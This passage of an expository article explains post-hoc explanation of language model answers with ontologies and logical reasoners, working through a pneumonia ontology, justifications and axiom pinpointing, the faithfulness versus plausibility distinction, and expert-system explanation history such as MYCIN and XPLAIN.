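# Explaining language model answers with ontologies and logical reasoners

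## Ontologies, entailment and what an explanation can be about

A large language model learns from large amounts of text and answers questions by producing one word, or fragment of a word, after another. Its answers come with no record of how the model produced them. If a user asks for reasons, the model generates more text, which may be unrelated to the computation behind the answer. One response is to look for reasons outside the model, using a second program that works by formal logic. This program compares the finished answer with an ontology, a machine-readable set of statements about the classes, individuals and relations of a domain such as medicine, and picks out the statements that support the answer or conflict with it.

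Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe this method in two sentences. After a language model has answered, a reasoning engine aligns the answer with an ontology, derives "minimal entailment paths" and puts them into words as "because-clauses". They call this neuro-symbolic post-hoc explanation. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with a system of logic, and "post-hoc" means that the explanation is produced after the answer, by a different process. They did not build or test such a system. Their paper is mostly a history of the Semantic Web, the project that Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila outlined in 2001 to give web data a meaning that programs can process, and its evidence consists of publication counts.

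The same passage sketches two other ways to combine ontologies with language models. The ontology can restrict the model while it writes, so that everything the model mentions has to match a concept in the ontology. Or the model can look up facts in a knowledge graph, a network of explicitly labelled facts, before it answers. Post-hoc explanation, unlike both, does not intervene in how the model produces its answer. This is a large practical advantage because the method should work with any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. But it also creates a problem, because the reasoning engine receives only the answer.

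Pitkäranta and Hyvönen see ontologies and language models as complementary. Inference over an ontology is sound, but people have to write the ontology by hand, and the reasoning takes exponential time in the worst case. Language models cover far more subjects and can handle messy data, but they have no built-in notion of truth.

For the explanatory pattern, they cite *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023), which distinguishes three roles for ontologies: as a shared reference model for people who design explainable systems, as a source of common-sense background, and as a way to make an explanation coarser or finer. To illustrate the third role, the paper uses a predicted heart attack. A doctor might want to read about asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping peak segment, while a lay reader would get "high blood pressure", a more general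 concept that the ontology links to those two. The paper makes a good case for ontologies in explanation generally, but it is weaker support for the pattern itself. The pattern goes from an English sentence to a logical derivation and back to an English sentence, whereas much of the work surveyed attaches concepts to the inputs or inner layers of a classifier. In one case, the researchers extracted a decision tree for loan applications and used an ontology to choose more general concepts for its branches.

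### A small ontology of pneumonia

An ontology consists of axioms, each a statement in a logical language. In Confalonieri and Guizzardi's university examples, "Every researcher is a person with a PhD title" is an axiom about classes, and "Bob is a researcher" is an axiom about an individual. Ontologists usually write axioms in a description logic, one of a family of logics for classes and relations that their designers limited so that programs could reason with them. Description logic also underlies OWL, the Web Ontology Language, the standard language for ontologies.

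Here is a medical ontology with seven axioms, in which BP stands for bacterial pneumonia.

| Label | Axiom | In English |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | BP ⊑ ∃causedBy.Bacterium | Every case of bacterial pneumonia has at least one bacterium as a cause. |
| a2 | Bacterium ⊑ Pathogen | Every bacterium is a pathogen. |
| a3 | ∃causedBy.Pathogen ⊑ InfectiousDisease | Everything that has at least one pathogen as a cause is an infectious disease. |
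| a4 | BP ⊑ BacterialInfection | Every case of bacterial pneumonia is a bacterial infection. |
| a5 | BacterialInfection ⊑ InfectiousDisease | Every bacterial infection is an infectious disease. |
| a6 | InfectiousDisease ⊓ GeneticDisease ⊑ ⊥ | Nothing is both an infectious disease and a genetic disease. |
| a7 | BP ⊑ LungDisease | Every case of bacterial pneumonia is a lung disease. |

The notation uses four symbols. The sign ⊑ means that the class on its left lies inside the class on its right, and can be read as "every … is a …". The sign ∃, followed by a relation and a class, denotes the things that stand in that relation to at least one member of the class, so ∃causedBy.Bacterium means "things that have at least one bacterium as a cause". The sign ⊓ means "and", and forms the class of things that belong to both of two classes. The sign ⊥ denotes the class with no members, or "nothing".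 Read word for word, a6 is "every infectious disease that is also a genetic disease is a nothing", which means that the two classes have no member in common.

All the axioms except a6 fit into the description logic EL, which *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) describes as widely used in biomedicine. EL is small enough that reasoning takes only polynomial time, as Confalonieri and Guizzardi note, so the exponential worst case applies to richer logics. Axiom a6 needs ⊥, which plain EL lacks but its extension EL++ includes. *Moose* (2026) lists ⊥ in EL++ and gives its meaning as the empty set.

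Some of these axioms are more medically accurate than others. The medical paper *Multi-drug resistant gram-negative bacterial pneumonia* defines bacterial pneumonia as an inflammation of one or two lobes of the lung due to bacterial infection, which is good support for a1, a4 and a7. Axiom a2 is false because most bacteria are harmless to people. Axiom a3 is too broad, because a school closure during an outbreak also has a pathogen as a cause and is not a disease. Axioms like a2 and a3 are unsurprising in an ontology, since whoever wrote them may have had only pathogenic bacteria and only diseases in mind, but a reasoner applies them exactly as written.

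### What follows from the axioms and what stays open

A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from an ontology and whether the ontology contradicts itself. A situation is a collection of things, together with a decision about which things belong to each class and which pairs of things stand in each relation. An axiom of the form C ⊑ D is true in a situation if every member of C there is also a member of D. A statement follows from an ontology, or is entailed by it, if the statement is true in every situation where all the axioms are true. *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025) gives the textbook definition, in which O ⊨ α means that "all models" of the ontology O satisfy the axiom α. In logic, a "model" is a situation that makes the axioms true, not a language model.

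Suppose someone asks a language model whether bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease, and it answers yes. Written as an axiom, the answer is BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease. This axiom is not among the seven, but they entail it. In every situation where a1 to a7 are true, every case of bacterial pneumonia is a bacterial infection by a4, and therefore an infectious disease by a5. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* uses the same pattern as an illustration, concluding A ⊑ C from A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C.

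There is a second way to get there. By a1, the case has some bacterium as a cause. By a2, that bacterium is a pathogen, so the case has a pathogen as a cause, and a3 makes it an infectious disease. The second derivation uses none of the axioms in the first, and neither has any use for a6 or a7. So the ontology yields two because-clauses for one answer:

- Bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease because it is a bacterial infection, and every bacterial infection is an infectious disease.
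- Bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease because it has a bacterium as a cause, every bacterium is a pathogen, and everything with a pathogen as a cause is an infectious disease.

Both are logically correct, but the second rests on a false premise, which the reasoner cannot detect. The reasoner can show only that the answer follows from the ontology, so the result is about as reliable as the axioms used in the derivation.

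The example also shows that "minimal entailment path" is ambiguous. It could mean a justification, which is a smallest sufficient set of axioms, such as a4 and a5, or a proof, which is the ordered steps from those axioms to the conclusion. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen do not choose between the two, and the difference matters to anyone who has to turn the result into a readable sentence.

The language model might next add that bacterial pneumonia is contagious. The ontology does not support this, though many readers would accept it on the ground that infectious diseases are contagious. We can show this with a situation containing only two things, a case of pneumonia and a bacterium that causes it. The case belongs to BP, BacterialInfection, InfectiousDisease and LungDisease, the bacterium belongs to Bacterium and Pathogen, and GeneticDisease is empty. All seven axioms are true here, and they stay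 true whether or not the case also belongs to a further class, Contagious, because no axiom mentions that class. The statement is true if the case belongs to Contagious and false if it does not, so the axioms entail neither the statement nor its denial.

A conventional database asked for contagious diseases would leave pneumonia off the list, and most users would take that to mean it is not contagious. OWL instead works under the open-world assumption, which treats whatever an ontology does not contain as unknown, not false. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen count this clash with ordinary database practice among the reasons why the more logical parts of the Semantic Web found few adopters. The assumption is sensible for checking a language model's answers, because an ontology of any size leaves out most of what is true. A checker that marked every unsupported answer as wrong would mostly be reporting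 gaps in the ontology.

Someone would have to add an axiom to settle the matter, and they would need relevant medical evidence to justify it. *Multi-drug resistant gram-negative bacterial pneumonia* lists aspiration, inhalation and the bloodstream as ways for the bacteria to spread, but this does not establish whether one patient infects another. No new axiom would overturn the earlier result, because inference in OWL is monotonic, which means that additional axioms can add conclusions but never remove any.

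An answer can also conflict with the ontology. Suppose the model had called bacterial pneumonia a genetic disease, or BP ⊑ GeneticDisease. The axioms already place every case of bacterial pneumonia among the infectious diseases, and a6 allows nothing to be in both classes. With the answer added, BP could have no members, which makes it an unsatisfiable class. The eight statements are still consistent, because they could all be true in a world where nobody ever gets bacterial pneumonia. Adding a single patient with the disease makes them inconsistent. Since people do get bacterial pneumonia, it is fair to treat an answer that empties the class as ruled out by the ontology.

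### Valid, plausible and faithful explanations

The discussion so far has covered only whether the answer follows from the ontology. A user who asks "why?" may instead want to know why the model gave that answer. The because-clause about bacterial infections does not answer both questions, although it appears to. Seeing why requires distinguishing three properties that an explanation can have.

An explanation is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) defines validity for reasoning in several steps, where each step consists of selected statements and one statement inferred from them. The chain of steps is connected if every selected statement either belongs to the given context or is the result of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each inference follows logically from its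 selection. The longer pneumonia derivation is valid by this definition. Its first step selects a1 and a2 and infers that bacterial pneumonia has a pathogen as a cause. Its second step selects that result and a3 and infers that bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease.

The usual reference for the other two properties, plausibility and faithfulness, is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Later papers keep this distinction. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) restates it for models that answer questions about images, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether an explanation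 helps its users achieve their goals.

Any of these properties can occur without the others. "Bacterial pneumonia is contagious because it is an infectious disease" is plausible but invalid, because tetanus is also infectious and does not spread from person to person. A proof of four hundred steps can be valid without convincing anyone who tries to read it. If a model answers yes to every question containing the word "bacterial", a report of that habit would faithfully explain its answer but give no good reason to believe it. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the reasoning steps a model writes out may reflect what it relied on and still be incorrect.

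The because-clause from a4 and a5 is valid, and most people would find it plausible, but the way the reasoner produced it gives no reason to think it is faithful. The reasoner used only the answer and the ontology, so it would have returned the same clause if the yes had come from a different model or a coin toss. It also found two separate derivations, and the ontology cannot show which of them, if either, resembles what the model did. The clause might match the model's computation, but knowing that would require evidence about the model.

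Wrong answers show this more clearly. If the model calls bacterial pneumonia a genetic disease, the reasoner can use a4, a5 and a6 to refute the answer. But no derivation from the ontology can show how the model reached it, because the answer does not follow from the ontology. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method for interpreting models should handle incorrect predictions just as it handles correct ones. A reasoner instead supports correct answers and refutes incorrect ones, and neither kind of explanation is about the model.

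Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar set-up, in which an extra component learns from human-written explanations to produce a text about the model's decision. They write that plausibility dominates in such explanations and that faithfulness is not guaranteed. They think confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst possible case. A logical reasoner has one advantage over a text generator, in that its derivations are valid. This improves the argument for the answer, but the judge still doesn't learn what the prediction was based on, and may even be more likely to mistake a valid argument for the model's reasoning.

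Asking users would not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, although the highlighted words had no part in the model's decision. Because-clauses could easily work the same way. If the ontology is good, a user who accepts answers that come with a derivation and doubts the rest will probably make fewer mistakes, but will have learned nothing about the model. In Sun's terms, that is utility without faithfulness. It may be all the user needs, as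 long as nobody presents the clause as the model's own reason.

Strict faithfulness is too high a standard, because any explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will likely never be found. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Judging the degree of faithfulness still requires examining the model, for instance by changing its inputs or intermediate steps and observing the effect on the answer.

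### Other uses of the word "faithful"

Quite a few papers use "faithful" in a different sense. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) divide faithfulness into causality (each step follows logically from the steps before it) and coverage (no essential step is missing). To build their benchmark, they took solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and either replaced one step with a version that does not follow or deleted some of the steps. They then asked language models to judge the results. This tests the written argument, so by this standard the derivation from a4 and a5 is perfectly faithful whether or not the answer came from a coin toss. Mittal and Arike contrast their notion with one that concerns a model's internal computation, but someone who reads only the title could easily miss the difference.

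Creswell and Shanahan combine both ideas by calling a system's reasoning faithful if its underlying computations mirror the standard definition of logical validity. To meet this definition, their system uses one language model to select statements and another to draw an inference from them without seeing the question. The system therefore uses the reasoning chain to reach its answer, rather than writing it afterwards. A language model still makes each inference, so the chain is valid only if that model infers correctly.

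Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, report that there is no consensus on what faithful reasoning is, and they compare two definitions using arithmetic. They trained small models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where the numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. Under the first definition, a model is faithful if its middle step and final answer are both correct. Under the second, the final answer must also depend on the middle step. If the 18 is replaced with a 20, a model that works from the middle step should answer 1, while a model that works directly from the original problem will still answer 96. Without this change, both models write the same chain. Wang and colleagues conclude that a consistent chain does not distinguish step-by-step reasoning from post-hoc explanation.

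Two other uses of "faithful" have little to do with reasons. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a faithful system translates an informal mathematical argument into formal logic without changing its meaning, though "accurate" would be a clearer word for this. In some work on hallucination, output is faithful if it sticks to what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse this second meaning with faithfulness to a model's internal decision process.

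Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's 2025 proposal has the same ambiguity. They call linking the words of an answer to concepts in an ontology a "first step toward faithful explanations". This is right if "faithful" means that the steps follow logically, because a reasoner cannot use the word "pneumonia" until it is linked to BP. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, the link is not a step toward faithfulness, because it specifies what the answer is about but not how the model came to give it.

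## Expert systems: from replaying rules to reconstructed explanations, 1970s to 1990s

Before language models, expert systems had already raised the question of whether an explanation has to come from the process that produced the answer. These programs apply a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to problems such as diagnosing an infection. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. The researchers suspected early on that doctors would not accept advice without reasons. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history of this work, reports that they later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

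### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, which means that it started from the question it had to settle and looked for rules that could settle it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation about an unknown organism in a patient's blood. Slightly simplified, the program proceeded as follows:

1. The goal is to identify the organism. Rule 003 can do this, but only if MYCIN knows which category the organism belongs to.
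2. The category becomes a new goal. Rule 037 can supply it if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.
3. MYCIN has already established the first three conditions. It has no rule that could settle the fourth, so it asks the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

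At this point the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then printed Rule 037 in English, with the conditions already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow, which was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. A second WHY moved up one goal, to Rule 003. Typing HOW traced a conclusion back to the rules and answers behind it. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had determined the organism's use of oxygen, it cited Rule 027. For the staining test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

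MYCIN could translate any rule into English without anyone having written an explanation for it, because the rules used a library of only 60 basic functions, each with an English template. For its explanations, it also used a "history tree", a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, and whether each had succeeded or failed. The explanation facility grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP.

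MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the rules it printed were the rules it had run. Scott and colleagues reproduce another exchange that shows why this matters. Asked how it knew that an organism was *E. coli*, MYCIN listed three rules, which had brought the certainty to .47, .55 and finally .74. It added that the doctor had also suggested *E. coli*, with a certainty of .3, in answer to question 9. The doctor could therefore see that MYCIN's conclusion rested partly on their own suggestion, which even a good medical argument for *E. coli* would not have revealed.

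### Why a rule is right

*Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989), a review of the field, judged that edited traces were helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users. One reason is that a trace shows only which rules the program applied. MYCIN could report that it had applied its rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it had no information about why the rule was correct. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to consider whether stained teeth are acceptable in an emergency.

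Clancey noticed the problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He found that the rules also concealed the strategy behind a consultation. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, which is sensible, but this plan was recorded only in the order of a rule's conditions. In other cases the order reflected no plan. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. If a student asked about the order, this explanation would be faithful to the program but wouldn't teach the student any medicine.

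NEOMYCIN was a redesign of MYCIN meant to make the strategy explicit. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out. None of these mention medicine; the program filled in the medical details during a consultation. If a doctor typed WHY when asked whether a patient, Mary, had a fever, NEOMYCIN replied that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. The doctor could also ask for the general principle without the details of the case.

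These strategic explanations were still faithful because the metarules ran the consultation, but only for the parts of the strategy that the metarules covered. Hasling and colleagues found that the system could not adequately explain actions hidden in ordinary program code, so they had to rewrite two basic functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. NEOMYCIN also did not explain why its metarules were good, which they left as possible future work. Some gap of this kind will always remain because, as Clancey points out, one can explain a causal link in ever finer detail, and explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds.

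William Swartout, then at MIT, worked on explaining the reasons behind the rules. His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too large amounts. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer, because it could only translate its own code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares it to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The translations also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a thyroid condition to a list of "reasons of reduction".

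Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system in which a program wrote the digitalis advisor and recorded how it did so. This automatic programmer used two sources of knowledge. The "domain model" contained facts, for instance that low potassium in the blood makes parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis has the same effect. The "domain principles" were general methods, such as checking for any finding in a patient that causes a dangerous change the drug also causes, and reducing the dose if that finding is present. The automatic programmer searched the model for such findings, identified low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a piece of the advisor for each.

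When the finished advisor asked for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why?", XPLAIN looked up the principle that had put the question there and printed the facts that had matched it. The resulting explanation ran from low potassium to fibrillation, noted that digitalis adds to the same danger, and concluded that the advisor would therefore reduce the dose. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, defines a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its domain. (This is not the logical sense of the word, a smallest sufficient set of axioms.)

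XPLAIN's justifications are faithful to how the advisor was written. Like the old version, the advisor did not use facts about fibrillation when it adjusted a dose. But the automatic programmer had used exactly those facts to write the advisor, so the explanation correctly described why the program contained that step. By contrast, Clancey describes a small program that took MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and restated their conditions as steps in the course of an infection. To explain the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. This may well be why the rule is correct, but MYCIN would have behaved the same way if the explanation had been wrong.

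Swartout's approach required a lot of work. Swartout, Johanna Moore and others developed it into a general framework, the Explainable Expert System (EES), but developers were slow to adopt it. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues suggest that developers may have found the extra layer of abstract knowledge onerous, since a system could reason well without it.

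### Explanations that depart from the reasoning

Michael Wick and William Thompson took the opposite approach and left the expert system as it was. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the system's line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem with its own knowledge. Barzilay and colleagues describe Wick and Thompson's system, Rex, as working in two stages. The expert system first reached its conclusion as usual. A second process then built a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion, using a representation of the domain completely separate from the expert system's own.

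The main argument for reconstructing explanations in a second process was that users would understand them. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the "line of reasoning" that the expert system followed from the "line of explanation" that the second process produces. If the real reasoning is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer can substitute a clearer way of reaching the same solution. Developers can also choose whatever reasoning method works best without worrying about how it will look to users.

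Wick adds that human experts do the same thing. They do not remember every step of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Clancey had seen doctors do something similar. They often reach a diagnosis through weak associations between findings and diseases, and only afterwards confirm it with a causal story, for example that the patient has pneumonia and so the bacteria must have entered the blood from the lungs. This is good evidence that reconstructed explanations can be clear and useful, but not that they accurately describe how anyone reached a conclusion. An explanation can even be useful when it is false. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid to bacterial meningitis by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose". Biologists have since discredited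 this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

However, a reconstructed account may hide how the system works. If Rex had explained MYCIN's diagnosis of *E. coli*, it might have produced a convincing chain of reasoning from the patient's symptoms to the organism, which a doctor would probably have found easier to follow than three numbered rules. But the chain need not have mentioned that the doctor had suggested *E. coli* in the first place. A good argument for the right answer could also hide a bad rule that happened to produce it. Wick saw a possible benefit too, since trying to justify a doubtful rule independently might reveal exceptions to it. This is a good way to test a rule, as long as the developers can still see which rules the system used.

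Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed "fidelity" as their first requirement. They wrote that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to earn trust, so the explainer has to build its text directly from the knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. They explicitly criticized text that programmers write in advance, which can become wrong when the program changes, and did not discuss Wick and Thompson. But an explainer with its own separate knowledge also does not meet the requirement.

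Wick recalls that researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation was a primary task, on the same level as solving the problem, and says that most participants at a 1993 workshop had come to accept that it was. This did not settle whether an explanation may depart from the system's reasoning, because someone can consider explanation a primary task and still require it to be faithful to that reasoning.

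Barzilay and colleagues raised a more practical objection to Rex, which was that it had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. They proposed a compromise and tried it in a program that recommended security measures for computer systems. Like Rex, the program had a second representation designed purely for communication, but the expert system filled it in while reasoning, so no separate process had to work out a chain of reasoning afterwards. The two representations could differ considerably. For example, "prevents" was internally a relation among five things, including a defence, its location and the damage it prevented, but the version for users kept only the defence and the damage. This design is sensible because the explanation leaves out details but still depends on what the system did.

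### What the ontology method shares with each design

The method that Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe shares features with both MYCIN and Rex. Like MYCIN, it produces an exact derivation, in which each step applies a formal statement as written. It is stricter than MYCIN in one respect, because MYCIN's rules passed on degrees of certainty, whereas a statement is either entailed or not.

A reasoner's derivation from an ontology shares MYCIN's main weakness. It stops at the axioms, just as MYCIN's trace stopped at the rule about tetracycline. Ontology developers could follow Swartout and record their reasons for each axiom. This would help users decide whether to believe the axiom, but they would learn nothing from it about the language model.

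MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they replayed the rules that produced its answer, whereas in this method the reasoner's derivation did not produce the language model's answer. Like Rex, the reasoner is a second system that works out a path to a conclusion another system has already reached, but it has less information to work with. Wick describes reconstruction as finding plausible connections between observed elements of the expert system's reasoning, so the explainer had at least some of the real steps, while the reasoner has none. Developers who distrusted a reconstructed explanation could also print the expert system's trace and compare the two, but a language model has no such trace.

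## Finding the minimal axioms behind a conclusion, 1995 to the early 2020s

In the 1990s, description logic reasoners sometimes drew conclusions that surprised their users, and gave them little or no help in understanding why. To help people who build ontologies, Borgida and McGuinness (1994) presented a reasoner's inferences as deductions in a uniform format in *Explaining subsumption in description logics*, a university report that became a conference paper the following year. (One class subsumes another if it contains it, so BP ⊑ LungDisease means that LungDisease subsumes BP.) McGuinness continued the work in her doctoral thesis. According to *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020), she translated the results of a system called CLASSIC into formal proofs and looked for ways to prune the unimportant parts.

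Later researchers mostly set proofs aside and looked only for the axioms responsible for a conclusion. They assumed that even in a huge ontology, a conclusion usually follows from a handful of axioms by an easy argument, so a user who sees those axioms can work out why the conclusion holds.

### Which axioms are responsible

Stefan Schlobach and Ronald Cornet encountered the problem in DICE, a terminology of more than 2,400 classes that the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam developed for classifying intensive-care patients. An early version described the brain as both a central nervous system and a body part, but also declared that nothing could be both. This made "Brain" an unsatisfiable class, along with the many classes whose definitions relied on it. The reasoner listed hundreds of unsatisfiable classes, but the developers had to find the faulty axioms themselves.

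In *Explanation of Terminological Reasoning* (2003), Schlobach and Cornet described axiom pinpointing, their name for finding the smallest sets of axioms that are enough to make a class unsatisfiable. In their worked example, seven axioms make four classes unsatisfiable. Pinpointing traces these failures to three small sets of conflicting axioms. One axiom belongs to two of the sets, so Schlobach and Cornet consider it the most likely source of the errors. According to Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn, in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (2007), Baader and Hollunder had already solved the underlying problem in 1995 as part of a method for adding default rules to a description logic.

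Researchers now call such a set a justification. Let O be an ontology that entails a statement α. A set J of axioms from O is a justification for α if it meets two conditions:

1. J entails α.
2. No proper subset of J entails α.

The second condition defines "minimal" to mean that every axiom in J is necessary for J to entail α, though other justifications may be smaller. In the pneumonia ontology, BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease has exactly two justifications, J1 = {a1, a2, a3}, which goes through bacteria and pathogens, and J2 = {a4, a5}, which goes through bacterial infections. J1 has one more axiom than J2 but is still minimal, because if any of its axioms is removed, the other two no longer entail the conclusion. The set {a1, a4, a5} also entails the conclusion, but it is not a justification because a4 and a5 are enough without a1.

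The definition also covers answers that conflict with the ontology. For the claim that bacterial pneumonia is a genetic disease, two minimal sets leave BP without members. One combines the claim and a6 with J1, and the other combines them with J2.

### Finding one justification

The simplest way to find a justification is to delete axioms one at a time. Baader and colleagues give the algorithm in seven lines. It first checks that the ontology entails the conclusion. It then goes through the axioms in a fixed order and asks the reasoner whether the conclusion would still follow without the current axiom. If it would, the algorithm deletes the axiom for good, and otherwise keeps it. For BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease, the run looks like this:

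| Axiom tested | Does the conclusion follow without it? | Axioms left |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Yes | a2, a3, a4, a5, a6, a7 |
| a2 | Yes | a3, a4, a5, a6, a7 |
| a3 | Yes | a4, a5, a6, a7 |
| a4 | No | a4, a5, a6, a7 |
| a5 | No | a4, a5, a6, a7 |
| a6 | Yes | a4, a5, a7 |
| a7 | Yes | a4, a5 |

The result is J2. The algorithm never has to retest an axiom it has kept. When it tested a4, the conclusion did not follow from the other remaining axioms, and later deletions only shrank that set. Since inference is monotonic, a subset cannot entail anything the full set did not, so a4 is still necessary at the end.

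An ontology with n axioms requires n + 1 calls to the reasoner, or eight in this case. In EL each call takes polynomial time, and so does the whole search.

The algorithm found J2 only because of the order of the axioms. By the time it reached a4, it had deleted a1, a2 and a3, which left a4 and a5 as the only remaining support. If it had started at a7 and worked backwards, it would have deleted a5 and a4 and returned J1, which includes the false axiom that every bacterium is a pathogen. When a user sees a single because-clause, the order of axioms in a file may therefore be the only reason it was chosen.

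### Finding all justifications and all ways to break a conclusion

To find the remaining justifications, ontology researchers borrowed a method from fault diagnosis. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Reiter asked which components of a malfunctioning system must be faulty to explain its behaviour. If engineers know several sets of components that each contain at least one fault, a diagnosis must include at least one component from every set. Such a selection is called a hitting set, and Reiter's method builds a tree to find the minimal ones. If axioms replace components and justifications replace the sets known to contain a fault, the same tree finds every minimal set of axioms whose removal breaks the conclusion.

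For the pneumonia example, the tree grows as follows:

- **Start with all seven axioms.** The deletion algorithm returns J2 = {a4, a5}. To break the conclusion, one has to remove a4 or a5, so the tree gets a branch for each.
- **Remove a4.** The conclusion still follows, and the algorithm now returns J1 = {a1, a2, a3}. This gives three further branches, which remove a1, a2 or a3 as well. In each case nothing entails the conclusion any more, and the branch ends.
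- **Remove a5 instead.** The conclusion again follows from J1. There is no need to compute J1 a second time, because it does not contain a5. Removing a1, a2 or a3 as well ends the remaining three branches.

The six finished branches correspond to the pairs {a4, a1}, {a4, a2}, {a4, a3}, {a5, a1}, {a5, a2} and {a5, a3}. Each pair is a minimal set of axioms whose removal breaks the conclusion.

The tree is also certain to find every justification. If it missed some justification J, the justification at the root would have to contain an axiom that is not in J, since otherwise it would be a proper subset of J, and J would not be minimal. The branch that removes this axiom leaves all of J in the ontology, so the conclusion still follows and the branch continues. The same argument applies at every later node if we again choose the branch that removes an axiom outside J. But the ontology has finitely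 many axioms, so this path must end, and it can end only when the conclusion no longer follows. That cannot happen while J is intact, so J must have appeared at some node on the path.

When justifications overlap, a branch can remove more axioms than necessary. Baader and colleagues give an abstract example that can be read as being about cats. Every cat has a parent that is a cat (ax1), every cat is a pet (ax2), anything with a parent that is a pet is an animal (ax3), and every pet is an animal (ax4). The conclusion that every cat is an animal has the justifications {ax2, ax4} and {ax1, ax2, ax3}. Removing ax2 alone breaks both, so the branch that removes ax4 and then ax2 did not need to remove ax4, and the program has to discard it.

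Developers need these sets to remove a wrong conclusion. When a conclusion is right, the same sets show how well the ontology supports it. Even if a2 is false and must be deleted, J2 still supports the claim that bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease. A checker that reported only J1 would make the answer look far weaker than it is.

### Tracking axioms inside the reasoner

The deletion algorithm and the hitting-set tree both treat the reasoner as a black box that returns yes or no, so they work for any description logic that has a reasoner. Most implementations take this approach. The alternative is to modify the reasoner to record the axioms it uses.

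Baader and colleagues did this for EL+, an extension of EL that can also state how relations combine. A reasoner for EL+ starts from trivial facts, such as that every case of pneumonia is a case of pneumonia, and applies a few rules until they yield nothing new. In the modified version, every derived statement carries a label that records which axioms it came from. For the pneumonia ontology (without a6, which EL+ cannot express and which plays no part here), the process could run as follows:

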